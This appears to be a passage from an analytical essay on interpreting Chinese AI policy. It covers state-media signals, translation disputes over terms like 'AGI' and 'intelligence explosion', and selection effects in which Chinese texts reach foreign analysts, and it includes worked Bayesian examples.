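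The 2019 trade talks with the United States tested the index on events that had not yet happened. The articles behind that year's jump in the index stressed industrial policy and support for state firms, so its developers thought Beijing was unlikely to make the structural changes that Washington wanted. Zhong (2024) recalls in *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* that the talks collapsed two weeks after the index pointed to no substantial concessions. The prediction was correct, but anyone who simply assumed that Beijing would not make concessions would have predicted the same outcome.

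The failures are worrying for forecasts of Chinese AI policy because major AI decisions could resemble the ones this method missed. A secret AGI programme would resemble Mao's operation in 1966. If China is a conditional racer, its decision to speed up after an American breakthrough would resemble the 2008 stimulus, which was a quick response to a shock from abroad. People's Daily is most useful for anticipating policies that the leadership needs the public to know about in advance.

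### Tough talk

Belligerent language can precede restraint, so an analyst who takes it at face value may infer the opposite of what the government intends. *The Art of Persuasion* (Wang 2025) attributes China's media campaigns during foreign disputes to the gap between public opinion and government policy. When the public is more moderate than the policy, state media try to stir people up. When the public is more hawkish, state media may use harsh language to calm people down, so that the government can do less than the public wants.

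The theory best fits China's reaction in July 2016, when an international tribunal rejected its legal case in the South China Sea. *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea* (Weiss 2016) reports that Beijing declared the ruling void. State media promised whatever measures were necessary against any provocation, but also told readers that the best response was to ignore the verdict, and police reportedly stood guard outside the Philippine embassy. A broader test across 21 Chinese diplomatic crises strongly supported the theory. But researchers classifying past campaigns already know how each dispute ended, knowledge that an analyst watching a new campaign lacks.

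Survey evidence helps explain why a government would talk tough without acting. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two national survey experiments on Chinese internet users between October 2015 and March 2016. One presented a hypothetical dispute, and the other reminded some respondents of recent events. Comparing the groups showed how the government's statements changed people's approval of its performance.

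*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports that people disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that proved empty. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint now by promising success later. Li and Chen (2018) likewise found, with 5,375 Chinese adults, that empty threats and commitments brought substantial disapproval, largely because respondents worried about China's international reputation.

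In Fearon's terms, an explicit threat ties the government's hands a little, and a vague one may not tie them at all. Even then, disapproval in a survey is far from a leader losing power, so Chinese leaders may be able to tolerate it. A specific promise about AI, with a date and a number that the Chinese public could check, therefore deserves more weight than a call for China to lead the world.

### Warnings before the use of force

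Official words have predicted action best when Beijing wanted an adversary to understand them. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, Godwin and Miller (2013) compared China's use of military force since 1949 with the public statements that came before it. They found that as warnings escalate, more senior people and institutions issue them and the language becomes more explicit.

In an early warning, Beijing might accuse an adversary of "playing with fire". Later, it declares that "China's forbearance has limits" and tells the adversary not to complain afterwards that it wasn't warned. Finally, it claims that others have forced China to counterattack. Military preparations, often visible, usually accompany these statements.

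Beijing gave such warnings before it fought in Korea in 1950, against India in 1962, on the Soviet border in 1969 and in Vietnam in 1979. It also gave them during the American build-up in Vietnam in 1965–68 and in four disputes over Taiwan between 1991 and 2004, but did not go to war. War therefore followed the warnings in about half of the main cases that Godwin and Miller discuss.

The warnings are still informative. China did not issue sequences like these in most of its disputes, so an analyst who saw one had good reason to raise the estimated chance of war well above its usual level. The peaceful cases are harder to interpret. To the authors, deterrence appears to have worked in some of them, but a sceptic could say that Beijing was bluffing. Its adversaries did not go further, so nobody saw what it would have done if they had.

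Analysts have no comparable record for AI policy. No Chinese government has started or stopped an AGI race before, so there are no known phrases that usually precede such a decision. The incentives also differ, because a government trying to deter an attack wants its intentions to be clear, while one trying to win a race may gain by hiding them.

### "Made in China 2025"

The clearest case of Beijing changing its language for foreign readers is "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan the State Council issued in 2015. It was much more specific than Deng's formula. It set a target for Chinese suppliers to capture 70% of the market for basic core components and materials in strategic industries by 2025, and officials wanted China to make 40% of its own smartphone chips.

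Eliot Chen, in *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?*, counted more than 1,400 articles mentioning the plan in People's Daily and Xinhua from 2015 to 2017. In March 2018, the US Trade Representative mentioned the plan 116 times in the report that effectively started the trade war. The two Chinese outlets almost stopped mentioning it on 17 May, and published only about 40 articles that did so over the following year. Five of those concerned relations with Europe, where Beijing seems to have thought the name less provocative.

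Reporters noticed at the time that Beijing was softening its message on Made in China 2025. In *Facing US blowback, Beijing softens ‘Made in China 2025’ message* (2018), a Reuters story published by Free Malaysia Today, three state-media journalists said they had orders not to use the term, although two others had received none. Chinese officials were telling foreigners that the most controversial parts of the plan were only proposals by academics. A Western diplomat predicted that Beijing would keep the policy but change how it talked about it.

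Beijing also retreated from the plan in domestic documents. Caixin Global's *Chart of the Day* (2018) reported that the State Council dropped it from its list of priorities for local governments in December 2018. Under Greer's argument about guiding cadres, that would look like a real change of policy, since local officials had to carry out the plan.

Other evidence suggests that the plan continued. The premier's annual report in March 2019 omitted it for the first time in three years, but the science and technology budget rose by 13.4% (Meng, 2019, *Beijing vows to upgrade country’s manufacturing in ‘two sessions’ conference*). In *Evolving Made in China 2025*, Zenglein and Holzmann counted 445 official documents on implementing the plan by the end of 2018 and concluded that Beijing had dropped the name as a tactical move. Mentions of "core technology", a phrase closely associated with the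 plan, became more frequent after the name disappeared.

These figures don't show exactly how much work on the plan continued after May 2018, because the budget covers all of science and some of the 445 documents date from before the silence began. Even so, an analyst who inferred from the silence that Beijing had given up its industrial ambitions would almost certainly have been wrong.

Anyone reading Chinese AI policy now has to allow for the same possibility. Suppose a government that was not pursuing AGI would leave it out of a national plan with probability 0.95, while one that was pursuing AGI and had no reason to hide it might leave it out with probability 0.2. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that China was pursuing AGI would then lower that estimate to 17% after seeing no mention of it. But if a government pursuing AGI feared another round of chip controls, it might leave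 AGI out with probability 0.7, and the estimate would fall only to 42%.

### Could readers have foreseen the military build-up?

Greer's main evidence that documents reveal intentions is China's military rise. In 1999 Michael Swaine listed five "myths" about China, including the idea that it could challenge American capabilities across Asia. Greer says all five are now true. An analyst who looked only at China's weapons in 1999 would have had to agree with Swaine, but one who read the Party's speeches and planning documents could have seen the purpose of the build-up long before China was able to complete it.

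This is a good argument against treating capability as the only hard evidence. It also fits the point about misleading one's own officials, because a military build-up lasting decades requires the leadership to tell many people what they are working towards.

However, Greer chose the example after learning how it turned out. A reader of the blog asked about the projects that Chinese leaders have announced and then delayed or never completed. To know how far to trust the documents, an analyst would need to count those failures and the important policies that no document had mentioned. Greer partly agrees, noting that America had grand intentions in Afghanistan but never had the capacity to realise them.

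Other critics worry about how analysts use the evidence. The Quincy Institute's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* argues that American assessments of China's military intentions often rest on inadequate, distorted or incorrect evidence. Greer thinks analysts can identify the Party's goals only by combing through hundreds of documents. Reading that widely guards against relying on one alarming quotation, but it also gives a reader with a fixed opinion plenty of passages to choose from.

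Documents also go out of date. *Deciphering China's Intentions* notes that hardly anyone reading Chinese texts in 1975 could have predicted the country's goals in 1985, because Deng changed them in 1978. Greer's argument is strongest for goals that successive leaders kept. AI policy is newer than those goals, and the technology is changing faster than the Party's five-year plans.

A reader could have foreseen the whole military build-up without knowing whether it depended on what America did. Similarly, even if China sincerely plans to catch up with American AI laboratories, that plan may or may not depend on what America does.

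## How do translation choices change the answer?

Analysts need to know what the words in a Chinese text mean, as well as who stands behind it and whether that person had a reason to mislead. Most Americans who argue about Chinese AI policy read it in English. Several key Chinese phrases can be translated to sound like either Silicon Valley or an industrial ministry, and readers of the English rarely learn that the translator had a choice.

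### The April 2023 readout

The most disputed phrase is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Tongyong* means "general" or "for general use", and the rest is the ordinary Chinese for artificial intelligence. On 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo met to discuss the economy, and its readout included this sentence:

要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险。

A roughly literal translation of that is "must attach importance to general-use artificial intelligence development, build innovation ecosystem, attach importance to preventing risks". Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* reports that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted the technology. If "general-use artificial intelligence" means AGI, China's top leaders had put human-level AI on the national agenda, but if it means "general-purpose AI", they had endorsed software like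 ChatGPT.

The first people to translate the sentence into English did not settle on one meaning. In *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, Irene and Westgarth translated the phrase as "general artificial intelligence" and then discussed it as AGI. SCMP's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* used "AGI" but explained it as a more powerful version of current AI, which could also describe an improved chatbot.

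Chinese readers could also take the term to mean AGI and still have modest expectations. In a research note dated the day of the meeting, the brokerage Zheshang Securities (2023) put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term and defined it as machines that think like people and do many kinds of work. It then recommended seven sectors to investors, including smart cars, household appliances and care for the elderly.

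William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the Chinese term clearly means AGI. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the computer scientist Pei Wang proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

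That is good evidence of how Chinese researchers use the term, but weaker evidence of what 24 politicians meant by it at a meeting on the economy. Hannas and Chang also conclude that both sides are talking about the same "endgame". Their evidence about vocabulary doesn't fully support this, because two governments can use the same word for a technology without wanting it equally or expecting it equally soon.

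ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, presented the opposing case in early 2025 as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Skeptic prefers to translate 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI", as does Kyle Chan (2026) in *Does China care about AGI?* Both rely on a People's Daily article from later in 2023 whose title repeated the Politburo's phrase. The passage Chan quotes contrasts 通用人工智能 with specialised AI, which can only do particular tasks with particular algorithms. Chan and the Skeptic infer that the Politburo was thinking of systems with many uses.

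But the contrast doesn't show that, because people who mean AGI in the strongest sense also define it against narrow AI. The writer also calls the technology 强人工智能, "strong AI", which in English usually means a machine with human-level intelligence, and sometimes one with a mind. The writer says too that it can 举一反三 "like a person". The idiom comes from Confucius, who expected a student shown one corner of a square to work out the other three.

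The writer's example is much less ambitious. The system takes in text, images and speech, and when it meets a new task it recalls similar ones and solves the problem creatively. A good chatbot that handles images and sound could arguably do most of that. The Skeptic adds that the writer described general-purpose AI as being in its "early stages", which fits ChatGPT and its rivals better than human-level machines that nobody had built. The writer seems to have seen one continuous path from ChatGPT to something like a human mind, and to have felt no need to say which point on it the Politburo had in mind.

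The article is also only an op-ed, according to ChinaTalk, so its author may not have known what the Politburo meant. Heide records that another state newspaper, Economic Daily, quoted the Politburo's sentence and defined the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Autonomy and creativity go beyond what "general-purpose" implies, but a system could have both without matching people at most intellectual tasks.

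Officials who had to act on the phrase mostly interpreted it modestly. The industry ministry made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces, for projects that planned data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors. Beijing's city government issued measures to promote 通用人工智能 within weeks, and Chan finds them hardly different from its support for ordinary AI. Heide noticed that the city also wanted research on reasoning, agents and aligning models with human intent, all of which interested Western laboratories pursuing AGI.

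Some made-up numbers show what a correct translation would be worth. Suppose a leadership aiming at AGI would have put the phrase in a readout, and meant human-level AI by it, with probability 0.4, and a leadership with other priorities would have done so with probability 0.1. Suppose also that either leadership would have used it to mean general-purpose AI with probability 0.4. A reader who starts at 50% and somehow learns that the Politburo meant human-level AI should move to 80%. One who learns that it meant general-purpose AI should stay at 50%. A reader who has only the Chinese phrase has to allow for both senses:

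likelihood ratio = (0.4 + 0.4) / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1.6

That raises the estimate to 62%. A reader who sees "AGI" in an English version and doesn't know that the translator could have chosen another term will raise it to 80% instead.

### The 2026 Five-Year Plan

The term returned in March 2026 in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the direction of Chinese policy until 2030. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* translates the plan's instruction as "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". In the next sentence, the plan promotes 通用大模型, "general-purpose large models", alongside models for particular industries.

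Qian thinks it was safe to read 通用人工智能 as general-purpose AI in official documents from 2017, but not today, because the drafters now treat it as a separate track from general-purpose models. This argument is good because Chinese companies had already released many general-purpose models by March 2026, and planners would be unlikely to ask anyone to explore pathways to something the country already had.

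Specialists still translated the phrase both ways. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Johanna Costigan wrote "general-purpose AI" and Paul Triolo wrote "artificial general intelligence". Costigan reads the Chinese word as describing how many uses the tool has, not how human its intelligence is. She also infers from the word "pathways" that officials see a longer-term goal, and notes that they left the term out of the government's annual work report. Her inference about timing is persuasive, but it fits Triolo's translation better than her own, because AI with many uses was not a distant goal in 2026.

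Chan's article shows how hard it is to translate consistently. He favours the milder reading of official texts, yet he translates 通用人工智能 as "AGI" when he quotes the term's only appearance in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, in a passing reference to mathematical research.

Even if "AGI" is the right translation, an American reader may picture the wrong thing. Qian reports that many leading Chinese scientists expect human-level intelligence to require a body and experience of the physical world, while American laboratories mostly expect to reach it by automating software and AI research. Zheng Nanning, one of those Chinese scientists, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. According to Qian, he thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and human surroundings and adjust its behaviour to them. Officials who accepted his view might spend heavily on robots and regard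 that as exploring AGI.

The mismatch can also cause analysts to miss relevant statements. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. Many people in San Francisco would see that as a step towards *recursive self-improvement*, a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. MiniMax did not use the term or its Chinese equivalent, so an analyst who searched for either would have missed the announcement.

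Analysts sometimes attach meaning to the Latin letters "AGI" as well. Company founders often use them, as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng did when he said 我们目的地是AGI ("our destination is AGI"), whereas officials write the term in Chinese. But Party writers translate almost everything. When Zhong Yan wrote about AI escaping control on *Qiushi*'s website in July, Hugging Face became 抱抱脸, a literal translation, and OpenAI became the "Open Artificial Intelligence Company". Zhong also reported Elon Musk's warning that AI might escape human control once someone achieved 通用人工智能. The warning only makes sense if the term means AGI, so Party writers sometimes use it that way, at least when reporting a foreigner's views.

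### "The" or "a"

The 2017 plan is better known for its goal for 2030: 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "become world main artificial intelligence innovation centre". ChinaTalk's Believer translates this as making China "the world's primary AI innovation centre". "A major world centre for AI innovation" would be just as faithful, because Chinese has no articles and 主要 (*zhuyao*) can mean "main" or "major". In the first translation China intends to be first, while in the second it wants to be among the leaders, which a fast follower could also achieve.

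The rest of the plan supports both translations. Its drafters refer to 世界主要发达国家, "the world's major developed countries", where *zhuyao* describes several countries. But they also wanted AI to be the 主要动力 of industrial upgrading by 2025, which is most naturally translated as "the main driving force". They could have written 首要, "foremost", to rule out sharing first place. Their choice of *zhuyao* slightly favours "a major", unless they preferred to leave it vague.

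The choice between "a" and "the" matters less than the phrase's frequent quotation suggests. In the same sentence, the drafters call for Chinese AI theory, technology and applications to reach a "world-leading level" overall, so they were ambitious under either translation. The goal also covers AI as a whole. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, Beijing's priorities at that time were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. A country could be first in all four without trying to build AGI.

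### "Explosion" or "burst"

In a November 2026 article, Qing Yuan writes that the danger to human survival arises during 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*). *Zhineng* means "intelligence", and *baofa* means "to erupt" or "to break out", used of volcanoes, wars and epidemics, though it can also describe a boom. In English, "intelligence explosion" is a technical term for a rapid rise in capabilities through runaway recursive self-improvement.

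Chinese has a closer equivalent of "intelligence explosion", 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), whose second half is the word for a bomb going off. A Sina Finance column, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026) ("Risks to human survival and frontier AI research"), uses it for a stage at which automated researchers make ten years of progress in one year or less. Qing Yuan did not use that term. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, translates *zhineng baofa* as "intelligence explosion", but reports that some Chinese readers take it as the looser "intelligence burst".

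A government that expected an "explosion" might conclude that the first to start it would gain a lead nobody could close, or that nobody should start it. A "burst" might refer only to the rapid progress of the past few years.

The context supports "explosion". Earlier in the article, Qing Yuan describes AI as able to 自主迭代, "iterate autonomously", and writes that advanced agents already show signs of 持续自我进化, "continuous self-evolution". AI then develops, during the *baofa*, goals humans did not expect, much as it does in Western accounts of losing control.

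However, *Qiushi* had printed similar language with a weaker meaning in May. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the frontier and competitive landscape of AI development"), Yu Xiaohui (2026), the head of a state research academy, wrote that AI was moving from "passive training" to 自主进化, which the published English translation gives as "self-evolution". His evidence was that the time between versions of the top models had fallen from months to weeks and that parameter counts had grown into the trillions. Companies could achieve both by working faster, without AI redesigning itself. Qing Yuan may have used such language just as loosely.

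"Explosion" still seems somewhat more likely, because Qing Yuan uses *baofa* alongside misaligned goals and human survival, and is probably borrowing from people who use the technical term. It is unclear how much of their theory Qing Yuan borrowed with the phrase. The warning about survival is equally explicit in either translation. Matt Sheehan calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, and that judgment doesn't depend on how *baofa* is translated.

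Chinese readers have had the same trouble with American English. After Xi's state visit in September 2026, the US readout used "super intelligence" where an earlier one would have used "artificial intelligence". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) treats the phrase as Trump's new name for AI. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accepted the American choice and kept talking about AI. A Chinese analyst who took the phrase in its technical sense could have concluded that the two presidents had discussed machines far more intelligent than any human.

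### Competition, race and commanding heights

Chinese writers distinguish competition, 竞争 (*jingzheng*), from a race or contest, 竞赛 (*jingsai*), which is also the word in "arms race". Counting how often *jingsai* appears could still mislead an analyst. Yang Jianlei used it in a Party journal in June 2026, in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?"), to describe a race over the size of models. Yang thought the world was moving on from that race to practical applications, where China has the advantage. Just before that, Yang had urged China to go from "following" to "leading", so analysts could quote the same page to support either a hawkish or a dovish reading.

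A count would also include foreigners' words. Zhang (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("Miailhe: what should we do if AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity?"), contains the phrase 超级智能的竞赛, "the race for superintelligence". The speaker is Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the association AI Safety Connect, who wants the race to slow down.

制高点 (*zhigaodian*), usually translated as "commanding heights", means high ground from which an army can control the land below. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition" in People's Daily. He also wrote that the world was passing from weak AI to strong AI. The Believer reasonably treats this as race rhetoric. The Party's Central Committee, which has far more authority than Gao, also called for seizing commanding heights in AI, but Yu reports that it specified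 产业应用, "industrial applications". If someone translating or quoting the Committee leaves out those two words, its instruction to use AI in industry sounds like a call to win a race.

Military language is common in the Five-Year Plan too. Martin Chorzempa quotes "storm heavily fortified positions" and winning the "strategic initiative" amid "fierce international competition", and compares them with the American goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Some of this language is less warlike in Chinese. In April 2025, for example, Xi called for concentrated effort to 攻克 core technologies such as advanced chips. The verb can mean capturing a fortress, but Chinese speakers also use it for curing a disease or solving a maths problem. The emphasis on competition, however, would appear in any reasonable English translation of the plan.

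### Checking a translation

Xi's remark about chips comes from a Politburo study session on AI, and analysts can compare several English versions of the session's readout. Xinhua, the state news agency, published two within days of each other: *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) and *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). CSIS, a Washington think tank, published its own translation alongside the Chinese text.

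| Chinese | Official English, 27 April | Official English, 29 April | CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 新型举国体制优势 | advantages of the new system for mobilizing resources nationwide | strengths of the new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide | advantages of the new national system |
| 自立自强 | self-reliance and self-strengthening | self-reliance and strength | self-reliance and self-improvement |
| 突出应用导向 | prioritize application-oriented development | prioritize practical application | highlight application-oriented approaches |

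All three versions have Xi stressing applications, so a reader can rely on that point. In the top row, the official translators convey 举国 ("whole-nation") more forcefully than CSIS does, so official English is not always softer. Official wording can also change, as it did when the state news agency revised its own within two days. It is written for foreigners, whom Beijing has had reason to reassure since "Made in China 2025".

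Comparing how the same body uses a word elsewhere often helps more. Later in the Chinese readout, Xi says China must achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to 占领先机、赢得优势 (literally "occupy the first opportunity, win advantage") in AI. A translator could render the second half as "achieve superiority". But 优势 also ends the phrase in the table's top row, where all three versions translate it as "advantages" or "strengths". "Superiority" would be defensible, because Xi presumably wants an advantage over somebody, but it suggests a dominance that the Chinese phrase doesn't necessarily imply.

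Agreement between translators is a useful check only if neither started from the other's version. Definitions in follow-up articles help when the author had the authority to interpret the original, which is doubtful for the 2023 People's Daily op-ed.

These checks settle most of the dispute over "race" and "commanding heights", and they make "AGI" the better translation in the Five-Year Plan. They do not show what the Politburo meant in April 2023, and probably only its members and drafters could say. The larger disagreement is hardly about language. Even if Hannas and Chang are right that 通用人工智能 always means AGI, Chan could still be right that Beijing doesn't expect AGI soon or organise policy around it.

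## Which evidence reaches foreign analysts, and which does not?

Foreigners know what the Politburo thought about AGI in April 2023 only from one sentence in a readout. A text on Chinese AI policy can influence an American official only if someone writes it, publishes it and leaves it online, and someone abroad can open it and thinks it worth translating and quoting. Some kinds of text get through these filters more easily than others. Because of this *selection effect*, analysts see an unrepresentative sample of what exists.

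### What Beijing publishes

The State Council gives its official documents serial numbers, so a gap in the published sequence indicates a document that it did not publish. In *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*, Brussee and von Carnap (2024) used these gaps to estimate that the State Council published 88% of its top-level documents in 2015 but only 68% in 2022.

Two researchers writing for the Berlin think tank MERICS collected the titles of Chinese documents cited in other documents and checked which ones they could find, to learn what the missing ones were about. The share of science and technology documents open to the public had gradually fallen since 2017. The best-known missing document is the science ministry's five-year plan for technology and innovation, which was due in 2022 and which the ministry kept secret. An analyst who searched the published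 plans of those years for an AGI programme would have missed one of the most likely places to find one.

China's disclosure rules don't apply to Party bodies, and they exempt internal procedures. Victor (2024), a former senior China analyst at the Pentagon, writes in *China's Thickening Information Fog* that policy planning under Xi has moved into secretive Party organs. Victor thinks this shift may be the most important restriction. Fewer people now know what the leaders are considering, and those who do are less willing to tell foreigners.

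Texts also disappear after publication. Brussee and von Carnap tested 3,863 links to official documents from 2021 and found that 22% no longer worked two years later. The usual cause was a broken or rebuilt website, and officials seem to have individually removed only about 2% of the documents. Even unintended losses affect what people remember, because the texts that survive are the ones somebody thought worth saving at the time.

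### What foreigners can open

In March 2023 foreign universities and research centres learned that they would lose access to part of CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic journals, theses and statistics. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reports that Qichacha, a database of company records, began asking users for a Chinese phone number. Outsiders could no longer easily check its records, which US government reports had relied on. According to BNN Bloomberg, the authorities targeted the local offices of Bain, Mintz Group and Capvision in the same months, so hiring a consultancy to look something up also became riskier.

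The Wall Street Journal reported that the restrictions were partly a response to American think tanks' studies, which had alarmed Beijing. One finding that press coverage linked to the closures was that the Chinese military hoped to use American-designed chips. The Journal named CSET, which confirmed that its CNKI access had changed but said it would continue its work. CSET researchers defended that work in Time as accurate and balanced. *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023), from CNAS, another of the think tanks blamed, argued that closing the sources made both countries less safe.

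The Journal's explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* gives the official reason as a routine cybersecurity review under data-export rules that took full effect in September 2022. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* mentions a reported directive from the security services. *Private Eyes* (Haver 2023) documents warnings from Chinese military writers, since at least 2020, that foreigners were mining public sources. The think-tank reports may have hastened a decision that officials already had reasons to make.

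Other China analysts criticised two of the think tanks for citing sources that Beijing then restricted. If publishing alarming findings tends to make Beijing restrict the sources behind them, the sources that stay open will increasingly be those that contain nothing alarming.

Since 2023 Beijing has reopened some sources and closed others. Chinese dissertations were available again by April 2024, according to California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources*. *Introducing the China Policy Document Navigator* (Naughton and Yang 2025) presents a new database of science and technology policy documents that had become hard to find. But military sources have continued to shrink. *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris 2026) reports that new rules in February 2025 limited what people may post about the armed forces, and that the leading journal *China Military Science*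 seems to be no longer publicly available.

In *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, Messingschlager (2026) calls this situation "post-access". Foreigners can still read a great deal, but only with permission that the authorities may withdraw. He makes the same point for policymakers in China Observers' *When the Evidence Base on China Becomes a Policy Risk*, describing "selective access, not a blackout".

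Access to people and archives has narrowed as well. Even before the pandemic, about a quarter of the foreign scholars who did research in China had been refused access to archives. The New York Times had 12 correspondents in the country in 2008 and two by 2024. About 700 American students went to China in 2023, compared with 15,000 a year in the early 2010s. Conditions are still far better than in the 1960s, as Victor points out, but for years to come the United States will have fewer analysts who have lived in China.

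### Who translates, and for whom

For decades the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, part of the CIA, translated foreign newspapers, speeches and broadcasts, and universities could subscribe to the translations. The CIA ended public access in 2013, and in 2016 it moved the service's successor into one of its own directorates, where few outsiders can use it. In July 2026 Morris was still urging Congress to reopen the service under the Library of Congress.

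Members of the public now depend mostly on think tanks, newsletters and journalists for Chinese texts in English, and these groups have reason to translate what their readers will use. Someone arguing for chip controls can use a general's call for dominance, and someone arguing for a treaty can use a scientist's plea for caution, but few readers would use a provincial notice about subsidies for machine tools. So the most alarming and the most reassuring texts are likely to appear in English first. Beijing also chooses what to translate for foreigners, as when China Daily published an English version of one scientist's warning about superintelligence.

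Brussee and von Carnap expected the shrinking supply of sources to make this worse. They predicted that extreme views would spread, including the belief that China is about to collapse and take over the world at the same time.

Software can now translate every article in a journal, which has largely removed the language barrier. Morris argues that people are still needed to judge which authors speak with authority. AI systems may be able to do much of that too, but they can't translate what Beijing withholds, and congressional aides still decide which articles to quote.

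### Who wants claims about China

Companies have used claims about China to ask Washington for money, contracts and lighter regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes several cases. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said his organisation would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One of the officials came to see the warning as a sales pitch. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian AI safety bill would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan, OpenAI cited China to support every proposal it submitted, including looser copyright rules for training data.

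The companies defend their positions on the merits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned that China could surpass America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, and he wants tighter chip controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Both may be sincere, and Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race have legitimate concerns. A company's financial interest doesn't make its claim about China false, but if the company would have made the claim whatever China was doing, the claim is weak evidence about China, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

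People who want cooperation likewise need reassuring evidence. Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper, one of whose authors calls the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The article lists CSET and RAND among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China, and discloses that Transformer's main funder has supported both.

Chinese readers also get a selective picture of America. Victor cites research by Lu Yingdan and colleagues, who found evidence that China's internet regulator encourages the spread within China of Western social media posts hostile to the country. Chinese analysts who relied on those posts would overestimate American hostility.

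### Correcting for selection

Suppose Chinese officials and scholars publish 1,000 texts about AI in a year, and 100 of those texts mention dominance. If translators pick 50 of those 100 and 50 of the other 900, dominance is mentioned in 50% of the texts English readers see but only 10% of the originals.

A reader who knows how often each kind of text was translated can undo the distortion by dividing each count by its sampling rate:

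| | Published | Translated | Sampling rate | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speak of dominance** | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100 |
| **All others** | 900 | 50 | 5.6% | 50 ÷ 0.056 ≈ 900 |

The corrected share is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

Readers usually can't do this, because someone would first have to find and sort all 1,000 originals, and translators rarely list what they passed over. Without the rates, readers can still test how much their conclusion depends on them. What matters is how many times likelier a dominance text was to be translated than any other:

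true odds = odds among translations ÷ that ratio

In the example the ratio is 9, which turns even odds among the translations into odds of 1:9 among the originals, so 10% of the originals spoke of dominance. With a ratio of 3 the share would be 25%, and with a ratio of 20 it would be less than 5%. A reader with only the translations could therefore defend almost any figure up to 50%, or a higher one if translators preferred reassuring texts.

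Analysts could, for example, machine-translate every article on AI in a year of *Qiushi*, sort the articles by theme and measure what share of each theme's articles others had translated or quoted in English. They would still need to allow for each text's authority, since one Politburo readout outweighs many scholars' articles.

Analysts can reweight translated texts to correct for translators' choices, but no weighting can recover texts that Beijing never released. Suppose 1,000 Chinese texts are public, 100 of them about dominance, and officials also wrote 200 internal papers about dominance. The true share would be 300 out of 1,200, or 25%. If half of the translated texts were about dominance, English readers would see 50%, and an analyst who corrected for translation would get 10%. That estimate would be too low because it corrects for the translators' overrepresentation of dominance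 but not for the papers kept secret.

Selection also affects how much readers can infer from a single alarming text. A newsletter that printed the five most alarming of the year's 1,000 texts could fill its space whether 1% or 10% of them were alarming, so its readers could not tell from those five which figure was right. The same is true of a newsletter that printed the five most reassuring.

### The Liang Wenfeng leak

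Private remarks are attractive evidence because the speaker didn't choose them for foreign readers. On 20 May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to prospective investors in a nearly four-hour online meeting. In July, a 42-page transcript spread across the Chinese internet.

The transcript's origins are uncertain. Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026) ("'Record of Liang Wenfeng's talk' from a WeChat group") printed the text with a warning that names and numbers might be wrong, because speech-recognition software had produced it and AI had tidied it up without separating the speakers. Yao (2026) describes searching for the original audio and not finding it in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* ("This 42-page PDF really is very 'Liang Wenfeng'"). DeepSeek did not confirm the document.

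The substance of the record is still probably genuine. Li and Wen (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng discuss in 3 hours 44 minutes behind closed doors?") that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the record to a Chinese newspaper. The record also matches earlier accounts, such as Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, which described Liang as repeatedly stressing AGI to investors in May.

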